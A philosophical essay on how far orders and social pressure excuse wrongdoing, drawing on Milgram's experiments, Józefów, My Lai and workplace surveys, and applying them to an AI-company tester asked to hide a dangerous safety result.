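If 100 people in a group of 1,000 are callous, and 95 of them comply along with 540 of the 900 decent people, then learning that someone complied raises the chance that she is callous only from 10 to about 15 per cent. Refusal is more informative, since only five of the 365 people who refuse, or about 1.4 per cent, are callous.

Compliance is stronger evidence of callousness when it is rare. Suppose that two colleagues have already refused, and that only 55 per cent of callous people and 5 per cent of decent people then comply. In the same group of 1,000, with 100 callous people and 900 decent ones, 55 callous people and 45 decent ones comply, so someone who complies is more likely than not to be callous. The overall compliance rate is 10 per cent, as it was in the version of Milgram's experiment in which peers refused.

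The mild conclusion in the first case depends on assuming that most people are decent. The overall compliance rate there was 63.5 per cent, but we would get the same rate if 63 per cent of people were callous and only 10 per cent of the decent complied. About 94 per cent of those who complied would then be callous. Milgram's baseline figure fits both cases, but other evidence favours the first, such as the misery of many obedient participants and the fact that 38 of 40 people who could choose the shock level never went past 150 volts.

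So a tester's manager or later employer should be slow to conclude from one act of compliance that the tester is a bad person. But the calculation doesn't measure how hard it was to refuse, so it can't show that refusing was too much to ask. The result would be the same whether the 60 per cent complied because of a terrible threat or because they wanted to get home early. Being decent in general also doesn't clear someone of a particular wrong, because the 540 decent people in the example still gave the shocks.

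### The policemen at Józefów

Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a German unit of about 500 men, most of them middle-aged and from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 it was at Józefów, a Polish village with about 1,800 Jewish inhabitants. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told his men that they were to send the Jewish men of working age to a labour camp and shoot the women, the children and the old. He then said that any of the older men in the battalion who did not feel up to it could step out.

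About a dozen did so. The battalion killed roughly 1,500 people that day. Other men asked for different duties or slipped away once the shooting had begun, but the historian Christopher Browning estimated that at least 80 per cent of those assigned to shoot continued until the end. He also reported that no defendant in the many post-war trials could document a case in which someone was severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

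The rate of compliance was therefore higher than in Milgram's baseline condition, even though the act was far worse and the men had an explicit way out. If common failure lowered what we can fairly demand, these men would have a better excuse than the participants at Yale. That conclusion is unacceptable, which is the strongest reason to reject a standard based on frequency.

Milgram connected his experiments with the Holocaust. He wrote in 1967 that it would be wrong to regard "just doing one's duty", the familiar defence at the Nuremberg trials, as a "thin alibi". Mandel (1998), in *The Obedience Alibi*, replies that Milgram's account provides exactly that. He argues that it reduces the killers' motives to a sense of obligation and leaves out ambition, greed and the pleasure of having power over a despised group. Adolf Eichmann applied to join the SS security service because selling oil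 products bored him. Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, recalled that his men stole the victims' valuables even though they risked the death penalty, so they were evidently able to disobey.

Mandel also argues that Milgram's own results do not support his explanation. At Józefów, the men had some choice, the victims were directly in front of them, and a few comrades had already refused. These conditions greatly reduced obedience at Yale. If the men had been acting mainly on orders, far more of them should have stepped out.

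This goes a little too far. Mandel calls Milgram's account strictly monocausal, but in a passage that Levy quotes, Milgram wrote that years of propaganda had prepared Germans to accept the destruction of the Jews. Trapp's offer also did not remove all the pressure, because a man who stepped out did so in front of his unit and left the killing to the others. Browning thought this weighed heavily with many of the men. So the case counts against the claim that orders explain the killing, but the situation may still have influenced it. The influence of comrades may help explain why an ordinary man from Hamburg took part in a massacre, but it comes nowhere near excusing him, because all he had to do to avoid murder was accept Trapp's offer and put up with his comrades' contempt.

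### Who is entitled to blame

The worry about hypocrisy raised in the Model Penal Code's commentary suggests another role for common failure. It might leave the wrongdoer just as blameworthy but reduce other people's entitlement to blame her, which philosophers call standing to blame. A colleague who regularly leaves awkward results out of his own reports is in no position to scold the tester for doing it once, even if what he says about her is true.

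Piovarchy extends this from people who have done the same thing to people who would have. His argument about Milgram's experiments runs roughly as follows:

1. A person lacks standing to blame someone for a wrong if she is not committed enough to the values that condemn it. (He takes this from the philosopher Patrick Todd.)
2. The obedient participants were not committed enough, since they did something seriously wrong that they could have avoided at very little cost.
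3. Most of us would have done the same for similar reasons.
4. So the participants are blameworthy, but most of us lack the standing to blame them.

Piovarchy estimates that 80 per cent of people or more lack standing to blame. That is higher than the 65 per cent who went to 450 volts in the version with the heart condition, but close to the 82.5 per cent (33 of 40) who continued past the learner's first demand to be let out. Step 2 of his argument also requires that participants were able to refuse, which is hard to reconcile with his other work, where he excuses people in many situationist experiments because their capacities were impaired.

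The conclusion explains why many people feel uneasy about condemning the participants, and it fits the evidence that people overestimate how soon they would stop. But step 1 relies on the idea that one failure under pressure can disprove a commitment. A participant who trembled and argued on the learner's behalf cared about not hurting people, though not enough to walk out. He can surely say afterwards that what he did was wrong, and say it about others too, as long as he doesn't pretend to be better than they are.

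The argument looks worse when applied to victims. Suppose the shocks had been real. The learner was an ordinary man, so he too would probably have obeyed if he had drawn the role of teacher. It would be absurd to tell him that he therefore had no right to resent the participant for shocking him. People harmed by a dangerous AI model would have the same right to resent the tester who hid the result, even if they would have done the same in her job.

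Lack of standing is therefore a reason for bystanders to be humble, and perhaps to keep quiet, but it gives the tester no defence. "You would have done the same" may be a fair reply to a self-righteous colleague, but it leaves open whether the tester did wrong, and it is no answer to the people she put at risk.

### Luck in one's circumstances

On Piovarchy's argument, the participant is to blame and a critic who would have done the same is not, only because nobody put the critic in front of the generator, which seems unfair. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed this problem, now called circumstantial moral luck, in the 1970s. He compared a man who became a concentration camp officer, but might have lived harmlessly if the Nazis had never come to power, with a man who lived harmlessly in Argentina, but might have become such an officer if he had not left Germany for business reasons in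 1930.

The difficulty comes from a principle most people find plausible: we should not judge people differently because of things outside their control. Neither man controlled whether the Nazis came to power, so if we apply the principle strictly, we must either blame the officer less or blame the emigrant more.

Blaming the officer less would excuse too much, because no one controls which temptations they meet, so every wrongdoer could ask for the same reduction. Michael Zimmerman instead thinks the two men may be equally blameworthy as people, although only the officer has done something for which we can blame him. This view keeps our judgement of the act but rejects the idea that a clean record proves a better character. It is hard to apply because we rarely know what someone would have done if tempted. An employee whose manager never asks her to hide a result might have been one of the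 14 per cent who refused in the Amsterdam experiment or one of the 77 per cent who complied.

Levy cites a more moderate view from the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who accepts that bad luck lies behind every crime but thinks it excuses a person only when it explains the crime completely. His test is hard to apply precisely, but it fits the policemen well. Bad luck explains why these 500 men faced the choice at Józefów while most of their neighbours in Hamburg did not, but not why a dozen stepped out and the rest stayed in line. We could count a man's character as luck too, but then nobody would deserve blame or credit for anything.

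## How people judge those who obeyed

Jurors, managers and newspaper readers do not work out a theory of luck or reasonableness before judging people who followed orders. They mostly think that an order reduces a subordinate's blame without removing it, and that it reduces a manager's blame much less. It is harder to say whether they are right, because some of them misunderstand the effect of orders.

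In 1979 the psychologist Günter Bierbrauer had people watch a re-enactment of one of Milgram's sessions, in which the participant went to the last switch on the shock machine. Some of them also acted out the participant's role. They still underestimated how readily other people would obey, so they had apparently attributed the man's conduct to his character rather than to the pressure on him. Martin Safer found a related mistake in 1980 among students who had watched Milgram's film. He asked how strong the shocks would be if participants could choose the level themselves, and the students guessed much too high. They seem to have concluded from the film that people will hurt a stranger even without orders.

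This habit is real but probably weaker than early experiments suggested. Glenn Reeder, Andrew Monroe and John Pryor argued in 2008 that people who read about Milgram's participants do use the situation to work out a participant's motives, and then judge his character by those motives. If so, an observer will think better of a man who seems to be deferring to a scientist than of one who seems to enjoy the job, even if both press the same switches.

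### A killing at gunpoint

In *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005) tested how motive affects blame when someone acts under extreme pressure. Their 72 participants, all students in philosophy classes, read about a man, Bill, who discovers that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers seize their flight home, hand Bill a pistol and order him to shoot Frank.

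In one version, four machine guns are pointing at Bill, and the hijackers will kill him, Frank and ten other passengers if he refuses. In another, troops have surrounded the plane, the hijackers are distracted, and Bill thinks he might be able to resist. Some students read that Bill had already decided to kill Frank and shot him willingly. Others read that he had forgiven Frank and was horrified by what he had to do.

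A second experiment, with 48 students, added a drug that made Bill's body carry out the hijackers' orders regardless of what he wanted. The table shows how strongly students agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that Bill was responsible for Frank's death. The first two rows combine results from both experiments.

| Pressure on Bill | Wanted to kill Frank | Did not want to |
|---|---|---|
| Some chance of resisting | 5.49 | 4.38 |
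| No realistic chance of resisting | 4.81 | 3.11 |
| Drug controls his body | 3.25 | 2.25 |

In a third experiment, students at another university gave a responsibility rating of 6.44 to a Bill who bought a gun and shot Frank under no pressure. The reluctant Bill who faced the machine guns scored about 3.3 points lower, and the Bill who faced them but wanted Frank dead scored about half that much lower. The willing Bill with no realistic way out even scored higher than the reluctant Bill who might have resisted. In the first experiment, ratings of responsibility also correlated with answers about guilt, wrongness and blame (0.78), so the students were not just saying that Bill had fired the gun.

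These results fit the view Doris prefers, which bases responsibility on whether a person endorses his motive. They also suggest that many people will hold a man partly responsible for something he could not avoid, as long as he wanted to do it. But the second experiment had only about eight students for each version of the story. Some may not have fully believed in the drug's effect, since the students rated even the reluctant, drugged Bill well above the bottom of the scale.

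Bill wanted Frank dead and had planned to kill him before the hijackers appeared, so the experiment shows only that malice can restore blame that coercion would otherwise remove. It did not test belief in a good cause, and it gives no reason to think that committed employees deserve more blame.

### Lieutenant Calley and his public

William Calley, the American lieutenant whose platoon carried out mass executions at My Lai, has probably been judged by more people than anyone else in American history who obeyed orders. *The My Lai Massacre*, a chapter by Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton, reconstructs what he and his men did. When Calley ordered Paul Meadlo and James Dursi to shoot a group of villagers, Meadlo cried as he fired, while Dursi stood beside him and refused.

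At his court-martial, Calley said he had been following his captain's orders and had learned in training to assume that all orders were legal. The judge told the jury that an unlawful order excuses a soldier unless he knew it was unlawful or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The jurors, all combat veterans, convicted him in 1971 of murdering at least 22 people. Several of his own men had refused to obey, which made it much harder for him to claim that an ordinary soldier would have seen nothing wrong.

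Most Americans disliked the verdict, according to two polls on Digital History. In a telephone poll of 522 adults, 11 per cent approved of the verdict and 79 per cent thought a life sentence too harsh. In a Harris poll of 1,600 adults in April 1971, 65 per cent disagreed with the finding of guilt and 24 per cent agreed.

The reasons people gave in the telephone poll suggest that the public did not accept orders as a full excuse. Only 15 per cent rejected the verdict because they thought no crime had taken place, while 56 per cent rejected it because many others shared the responsibility, and 70 per cent called Calley a scapegoat. Someone can believe that Calley was guilty and still object, correctly, that the army convicted nobody else.

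Kelman and Hamilton explored these attitudes in a national survey of 990 adults. Tyler (1990), in *The Social Psychology of Authority*, a review of their book, describes a basic split between people who held subordinates responsible for what they did under orders and people who did not. Kelman and Hamilton also asked whether the respondent, and most people, would have shot the villagers in Calley's position. Three kinds of answer stood out:

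- Some said that they and most others would shoot. They tended to think that a soldier under orders is not responsible for the result.
- Some said that nobody much would shoot, themselves included. They tended to think that orders don't cover killing civilians.
- Some said that most people would shoot but they would not. They spoke of their own revulsion, but they too accepted that individuals are responsible for what they do.

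The last group matters most for the excuse argument because they expected most others to obey and still did not conclude that obedience removes responsibility. They may well have overestimated their own willingness to disobey, as people usually do, but they distinguished what they expected others to do from what they thought others should do.

People's backgrounds also affected their judgments. Hamilton and Sanders, in *Corporate Crime through Citizens' Eyes*, report that people with more education, income and occupational prestige judged Calley more harshly. Men, people from the South and Midwest, and people with military experience were more lenient. Veterans may have better understood the pressure on him, or sympathised with someone like themselves. But the veterans on the jury convicted him after hearing the evidence, so knowing what war is like does not always make people lenient.

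Education was the best predictor of these attitudes, but Tyler points out that Kelman and Hamilton could explain very little of the variation between people. Their surveys also could not show that people who insist on individual responsibility are better at refusing orders. Tyler adds that well-educated leaders designed the policies that led to the crimes in Vietnam, so there is little reason to think people who judge an obedient lieutenant strictly would give better orders.

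### Orders and rank at work

*Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace* (Hamilton and Sanders, 1995) provides much more direct evidence about employees. In 1993, Hamilton, Sanders and their colleagues surveyed about 600 people in each of Washington, Moscow and Tokyo. Each person judged four stories, in which a worker dumped toxic waste, tested a new car too little, tested a new drug too little, or kept a report of pollution out of a newspaper. People later got hurt in all four.

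The researchers varied whether the worker acted on his own initiative, went along with a group, or followed a superior's instructions. They also varied his rank, so that the car story, for instance, was about either a design engineer or the head of the design team. Respondents rated his responsibility from 0 (none) to 100 (full). These are the averages from Washington:

| Story | Subordinate, own initiative | Subordinate, under orders | Manager, own initiative | Manager, under orders |
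|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic waste | 91.7 | 73.2 | 89.7 | 85.1 |
| Untested car | 70.2 | 44.5 | 69.8 | 58.9 |
| Untested drug | 81.1 | 54.9 | 82.8 | 77.6 |
| Suppressed news | 54.5 | 54.7 | 66.4 | 68.6 |

Leaving aside the newspaper, orders lowered a subordinate's rating by an average of 23 points in Washington (nearly 30 per cent), 28 in Moscow and 32 in Tokyo (about 40 per cent). For managers, the average reduction was only 7 to 13 points. Going along with colleagues lowered subordinates' ratings about half as much as orders did. Respondents treated orders as mitigation rather than an excuse, since even the lowest rating in the survey, for the Tokyo version of the engineer who skipped tests under orders, was 36.6.

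The answers from the three cities were strikingly similar, given that most of the employed Muscovites still worked for the state. Hamilton and Sanders expected orders to matter more in Japan and Russia, and the averages lean that way, but the statistical tests supported this only weakly.

Hamilton and Sanders acknowledge a flaw in their comparison of ranks. In the toxic waste story, the manager tells the foreman to dump waste in the river, but the vice president only tells the manager to save money. The manager therefore turns a vague policy into a harmful order, which is different from carrying one out as the foreman does. The stories are realistic because real companies work this way, but we can't tell how far respondents were reacting to rank itself rather than to the wider choice that came with it.

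It is also unclear why orders made almost no difference to the newspaper reporter's rating. Hamilton and Sanders suggest that people expect a professional such as a reporter to be independent. But the car designer was also a professional, and orders lowered his rating more than the foreman's in all three cities. Or people may think differently about hiding a danger from the public, since readers rely on a reporter to tell them what his employer would rather leave out.

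This matters for the tester at a frontier AI company whose manager tells her to leave a dangerous result out of a safety report. She resembles the laboratory technician, because her own company makes the product, and orders lowered the technician's rating considerably. She also resembles the reporter, because her wrong is withholding a warning from people who depend on it. The survey is more than thirty years old, and its averages combine accidents with negligent and deliberate acts, so we can't infer from it what people today would say about someone who knew the result was dangerous. At most, it gives her some reason to expect that people would blame her manager more.

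People may blame those in charge for harm they did not order. In experiments about pets, robots and children, *The Double Standard of Ownership* found that people often blamed owners and other authorities for harm their subordinates did, but did not praise them correspondingly more for good results. However, an employee is an adult who can refuse, so blaming her employer is no reason to excuse her as we might excuse a pet.

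### Whether to trust these judgments

The case for taking them seriously runs roughly like this:

1. Blaming someone means holding her to a standard that others may fairly expect her to meet.
2. Many standards at work, such as what a technician may leave to the scientist in charge, exist only because people share them.
3. So if people widely agree about how much an order excuses, their agreement is evidence about how much blame an employee deserves.

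Step 2 is plausible for duties that come with a role. If everyone in a laboratory understands that the scientist decides which tests to run, a technician who follows the scientist's decision hasn't broken anyone's trust. But the duty not to poison people downriver doesn't depend on what a company or a city has come to accept. In a poll that didn't include the villagers' families, a large majority thought Calley's sentence was too harsh, which shows the danger of relying on agreement alone.

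Critics of these judgments can argue in the opposite direction:

1. Observers underestimate how strongly a situation affects what people do, and most of them would have complied themselves.
2. Their blame depends on this mistake.
3. So it is too harsh, and we should correct it before relying on it.

Bierbrauer's and Safer's results support the first half of step 1, and Milgram's baseline condition supports the second half, at least for situations like his. Step 2 is the weak point, because the people who expected most others to shoot at My Lai did not need to underestimate the situation's influence to hold soldiers responsible.

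The argument is stronger against the size of the reduction that people allow for orders. An observer who reads that "the plant manager tells Nick to dump chemical waste" learns that there was an order but doesn't feel the embarrassment of refusing it. If that embarrassment deserves some leniency, a reduction of 30 per cent may be too small. But the observer also doesn't hear from the people who fell ill, and hearing from them might make him harsher. The surveys don't show which of these two omissions has the larger effect.

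Observers also make mistakes that don't come from underestimating situations, and some make them too lenient. Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers who commit war crimes* describes a survey by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino about an imaginary war, in which many respondents excused crimes by soldiers whose cause they thought just. But about 22 per cent would have executed unenthusiastic conscripts merely for fighting on the unjust side. A good cause may affect whether a soldier should fight, but it can't make murdering prisoners acceptable. Some people may likewise judge an AI company's employees by what they think of the company.

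People probably also make a mistake when they divide blame. Hamilton and Sanders found that when respondents held one person in a company more responsible, they held others less responsible, as if the total were fixed. That makes sense when the question is who caused most of the damage, but blaming one person more is not in itself a reason to blame another less. If respondents lowered the subordinate's rating simply because they had found someone worse, he didn't deserve all of that reduction.

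The surveys are therefore poor evidence of exactly how much leniency subordinates deserve. They are better evidence that subordinates deserve more leniency than managers, because there is a good reason for that view besides its popularity, which is that managers can often prevent the harm by not giving the order. No similar reason supports a reduction of 30 per cent over 20 or 50, and a jury or disciplinary panel would still have to ask what the employee knew, what she stood to lose and what she could have done instead.

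## What people owe once they know they are susceptible

An employee may know before she takes a job that people usually give in to pressure of this kind. If she has read about Milgram, she can hardly say afterwards that the pressure took her by surprise, and a critic may ask what she did to prepare for it. The complaint has four steps:

1. Someone who knows that a type of situation leads many people to do wrong should suppose that it could do the same to her.
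2. If she can avoid, change or prepare for such a situation without great sacrifice, she ought to.
3. If she neglects to do so and later gives in, her failure is partly the result of that neglect.
4. So the pressure excuses her less than it would excuse someone who had no warning.

Step 4 has a precedent in the Model Penal Code's exception to duress for people who recklessly exposed themselves to coercion.

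Step 3 relies on tracing, as when we blame a drunk driver for having chosen to drink. Most of Milgram's participants could probably have refused, so we can blame people like them for the act itself. Tracing matters more when someone asks for leniency. The exhausted engineer who switched off a model's monitoring at four in the morning deserves less leniency if she had insisted on being on call alone and had turned down a colleague's offer to share the night shift.

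### What she had to foresee

Because tracing requires foresight, it may apply to fewer cases than people suppose. Manuel Vargas raised this objection in 2005 with a story about Jeff, a boy who envies the popular boys at school and deliberately makes himself a jerk like them. Years later, as a manager, he lays off staff with thoughtless cruelty. No teenager could have foreseen those dismissals, so it seems wrong to trace his blame back to his decision at school. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Jeff only needed to foresee that he would treat people badly, not the particular dismissals.

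By that standard, it is enough that a tester at a frontier AI company could expect someone, at some point, to ask her to play down a danger. She need not have foreseen which manager would ask or which result she would be asked to leave out. But the description of what she could foresee can't be too general. Everyone who takes a job can foresee that work will sometimes be stressful, and if that were enough, nobody could ask for leniency because of stress.

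The precaution she neglected must also have had a real chance of working. If no precaution would have made her firmer, we might call her careless, but we couldn't trace her later failure to her carelessness. So the argument depends on whether people who know they are susceptible can do anything useful about it.

### Whether knowing helps

In *Situationism and Agency*, the philosophers Mele and Shepherd argue that knowing about one's susceptibility does help. People who learn about a hidden influence on their conduct can try to counteract it, so Mele and Shepherd want children to learn the limits of obedience as well as its uses. Their first example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. Passengers normally leave trouble to the crew, but Mele and Shepherd expect that passengers who know about the attacks would now fight back. They are probably right, but the example supports a different conclusion,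 because people learned from the attacks what hijackers might intend to do and could act on that without knowing anything about the psychology of obedience.

Their laboratory evidence concerns the implicit association test, which infers hidden bias from how fast people sort faces and words. Xiaoqing Hu and colleagues had people take the test twice. On the difficult pairings, those who simply repeated it were 45 milliseconds faster the second time, while those the researchers told to speed up were 168 milliseconds faster. So people can deliberately change even a response that takes less than a second. However, they were pressing keys at a computer, and nobody in the room was insisting that they do the opposite.

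People are less likely to help when others are present. In 1978, Arthur Beaman and colleagues published a direct test of whether teaching people about this effect changes what they do, although Mele and Shepherd later wrote that they knew of "no direct evidence" that it does. According to InThinking's *Beaman et al (1978)*, 40 psychology students saw a film or heard a lecture about why bystanders fail to help, while another 40 heard a lecture on obesity or nothing at all. Two weeks later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, each student came across a man lying on the floor while an actor posing as a fellow participant ignored him. Of the students who had learned about bystanders, 42.5 per cent helped, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

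This evidence is encouraging but weak. The percentages represent 17 of 40 students and 10 of 40, and even if the teaching had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance at least one time in ten. Calling out to the man or mentioning him to the experimenter counted as helping, but more than half of the students who had learned about the problem did neither.

An experiment of that size needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The best large body of related evidence comes from a different kind of intervention, programmes that train students to step in when they see a sexual assault or its warning signs. Kettrey, Marx and Tanner‐Smith (2019), in *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault among adolescents*, combined 27 studies, 21 of them randomised trials. The programmes increased intervention one to four months later, but by six months the effect was no longer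 statistically significant. Their effects on knowledge and attitudes were inconsistent, so it is unclear whether knowledge caused the change in behaviour.

The programmes also had no detectable effect on how often participants committed assaults themselves. Teaching people about obedience may therefore not reduce it, because an obedient employee is doing the harm rather than watching it. The parallel is imperfect, since most of Milgram's participants were unhappy about what they were doing and may have been more willing than people who commit assaults to accept help in stopping.

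### Why the knowledge is hard to use

Neil Levy, in *Comment on “Situationism and Agency”*, is more doubtful about education. (He is not the Levy who wrote about situationism and criminal law.) He says people tend to disbelieve findings like these, and that those who believe them often make an exception for themselves. Most doctors, for example, accept that gifts from drug companies influence their colleagues but deny being influenced themselves.

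Grzyb and Dolinski found the same pattern with obedience in their Polish survey. They had expected people who knew Milgram's results to see less difference between themselves and others, but these people saw more. Grzyb and Dolinski fear that pupils who learn about Milgram at school will conclude only that other people can be cruel.

Someone who accepts that she is susceptible still has to notice the influence while it is acting on her and judge how strongly to correct for it. Neil Levy points out that this takes attention, which people lack when they are in a hurry, and that the situation itself may make them feel hurried when they are not.

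Two experiments in *Moral Character, Moral Behavior* suggest that some influences are harder to notice than others. In one, artificial smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in forms. Eighteen of the 24 who were alone reported it within four minutes, but only one of the ten sitting with two unconcerned actors did. In the other, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom, and many who thought others were listening did nothing. These students were visibly upset, whereas the passive bystanders who could see that others were calm seemed relaxed. Nothing reminds a relaxed person of what she has read about groups. Milgram's participants usually had plenty to remind them, so knowing about these influences may help more against a direct order than in a meeting where everyone looks comfortable.

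### Choosing the situation

Doris gives different advice in *Lack of Character*. Suppose your spouse is away and a colleague with whom you have long flirted invites you to dinner. If you trust your character to keep you from misbehaving, you will go. Doris thinks you should stay at home, because people do better to choose their situations carefully than to rely on being strong once they are in them. The philosopher Christian Miller likewise recommends "putting ourselves in positive situations", according to Wake Forest University (2017), though he also recommends learning about the obstacles to good character.

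Milgram's results support choosing situations carefully over relying on firm intentions. Someone who wanted to avoid giving a stranger 450 volts would have had a much better chance in the version where participants chose the shock level than in the baseline condition, even with firm intentions. Participants could not choose their version, and a job applicant can't easily tell which of two managers will ask her to hide something, but she can ask whether the company's testers have ever blocked a release and what happened to them afterwards.

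Staying away also has a drawback here that it didn't have with the dinner. A company that builds dangerous technology needs people who will object, and if everyone who doubts they would stand firm avoids those jobs, the jobs will go to people who are too sure of themselves. For someone with a good reason to be there, changing the situation is usually better than avoiding it. Neil Levy sees it as good news that people can do this in advance, without having to outthink their biases on the spot. He mentions evidence that meeting more female academics at a college makes students' responses on the implicit association test more egalitarian.

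### Precautions an employee can take

The best-supported precaution is to write down a stopping point before starting. Psychologists use the term "implementation intention" for a plan that states when, where and how a person will act. Across 94 tests, such plans had a medium-to-large effect on average. In one exercise study that Mele and Shepherd describe, motivating people and informing them about heart disease raised the share who exercised from 29 to 39 per cent. When participants also planned their exercise, 91 per cent exercised. This suggests that people who learn about their weakness but make no plan have missed the more useful step.

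But people put off exercise without anyone forbidding it. Mele and Shepherd say they are not offering these plans as a solution for participants in the classic experiments. Planning may work less well when an employee has to defy her manager than when she only has to overcome her own reluctance to exercise. Researchers could test this by having half the participants in a shock experiment write down beforehand that they will stop if the learner asks to be released.

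A written stopping point could also help keep an employee's standards from drifting, as a limit set in advance can for a company. Mele and Shepherd cite a study in which people who settled on hiring criteria before learning the candidates' sex showed less bias. A tester who decides in January what a safety report due in June must include is not yet trying to please anyone about that report. The plan has to be specific. "I will resign if things become unethical" is useless, because she will have to decide what counts as unethical when she least wants to resign. "I will not sign a report that leaves out a failed test" is much harder to reinterpret. Neil Levy's objection still applies, since she can plan only for requests she can imagine, and the one she wrongly agrees to may be quite different.

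She can also agree with colleagues to speak up. Seeing peers refuse greatly reduced obedience in Milgram's experiment, but seeing one person refuse early made little difference in Burger's, so it would be sensible to involve more than one colleague and to agree that the second will speak straight after the first. Milgram's refusers were actors who had promised the participant nothing, so his result doesn't show how reliably colleagues would keep such an agreement. The agreement may still help, because many people seem to obey out of a feeling that they owe it to the experimenter to finish, and a promise to a colleague would give an employee an opposing obligation.

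Consulting someone outside the chain of command makes sense because people are more realistic about others than about themselves. A friend who knows Milgram's results may predict an employee's conduct better than the employee can. Mele and Shepherd also report that people search more fairly for evidence against their own view when they imagine that their job is to find rule-breaking. A real inspector or an independent lawyer should be better still than an imagined one. But having a channel is not enough, because only 9 per cent of the students in Amsterdam used the ethics committee's mailbox. An employee would do better to arrange a regular conversation in advance than to rely on seeking one out under pressure. If her work is confidential, she should also find out beforehand whom she may lawfully talk to.

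The last precaution is for an employee to keep the means to leave, such as savings, a current CV and a standard of living that does not depend on shares she has yet to receive. There is little evidence that this makes people refuse. Milgram's participants could keep their money if they left, and most in the baseline condition stayed. The precaution mainly affects whether she can later use money as an excuse. Someone who could live for a year without a salary can't say that she had to choose between the report and paying her rent, and someone who could have saved from a large income but spent it all deserves less sympathy if she says so. A colleague who supports her parents or needs the job for her visa may be unable to take this precaution, and then we can't blame her for not taking it.

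### How much to ask of her

These precautions may seem a lot to demand of somebody who has done nothing wrong yet. Nobody can prepare for every smell and passing mood that might affect her, so the duty has to be limited to serious harms that she can foresee. The American judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the opinion about the tugboats without radios, proposed a rule for cases of negligence in 1947. A person should take a precaution if

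B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is how bad the harm would be. For a precaution that makes the harm less likely without preventing it, P should be the amount by which the probability falls. An evening spent writing down a stopping point passes this test easily, even if it helps only a little.

The formula can also be too demanding. If L is the death of everyone, it requires almost any sacrifice, and an engineer who takes that danger seriously would have to give up her friends and her sleep for a tiny gain in firmness. There must be some limit to what others can ask of one person. The easy precautions fall well within that limit, so neglecting them is hard to defend.

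Nearly everyone makes the mistake of exempting themselves without noticing, which is a reason to blame people less for preparing poorly. But they still have a duty to prepare. A doctor who knows that gifts sway his colleagues has enough evidence that gifts could sway him too. He doesn't have to feel weak to refuse them, just as a driver doesn't have to expect a crash to wear a seat belt.

The objection that this duty excuses employers is stronger. A manager can protect a whole team by not giving a harmful order, while each employee's precautions protect only against her own failure and may not work. A company could even exploit the duty by showing new staff a film about Milgram and later telling anyone who gave in that it had warned her. The effect of the bystander programmes faded, which suggests that one such session would do little. A company that relied on it while punishing people who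 objected would deserve most of the blame. An employer's neglect still doesn't excuse an employee's, but it affects what she could usefully have done. If her contract barred her from taking outside advice, she is not at fault for failing to seek it.

### Staff who knew before they joined

Many people who join a frontier AI company have read warnings about its technology, some of which come from the company itself. It is less clear how many also know about the obedience research. Only 89 of the 564 people in Grzyb and Dolinski's survey said they knew Milgram's work, although the survey excluded students and graduates of psychology, sociology and education. The share is probably higher among AI researchers, but any particular engineer may not have heard of him.

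Suppose an engineer joined an AI company because she thought AI was dangerous and wanted to make it safer. She foresaw danger from the technology, but not necessarily that she would one day help hide a failed test because her manager was in a hurry. Since she knew of the danger, she can't easily say she didn't realise the test was important. But that knowledge weakens the excuse that she was pressured only if she also had reason to expect the pressure. After the public resignations and open letters of 2026, most new recruits to these companies have some reason to expect it, and someone who has studied Milgram has more.

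A recruit who knew she was susceptible to social pressure and did nothing to prepare can still ask for leniency if her manager threatened her or kept her up all night. She has a poor claim to it if she says only that the meeting was awkward and everyone else had agreed, because she had read about those pressures and could have prepared for them with little effort.

Suppose a second recruit wrote down her stopping point, told a friend about it, saved a year's salary, and then signed the misleading report anyway. She did what she reasonably could beforehand, so she can't be blamed for earlier neglect. But she also can't say that the change was too gradual to notice, because she had described it in writing, or that she couldn't afford to refuse. Her preparation may therefore leave her with fewer excuses than the first recruit. That seems harsh on the more conscientious recruit, but if she took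 her precautions seriously, she wanted them to make it harder for her to give in, and an excuse she could rely on would have made it easier.
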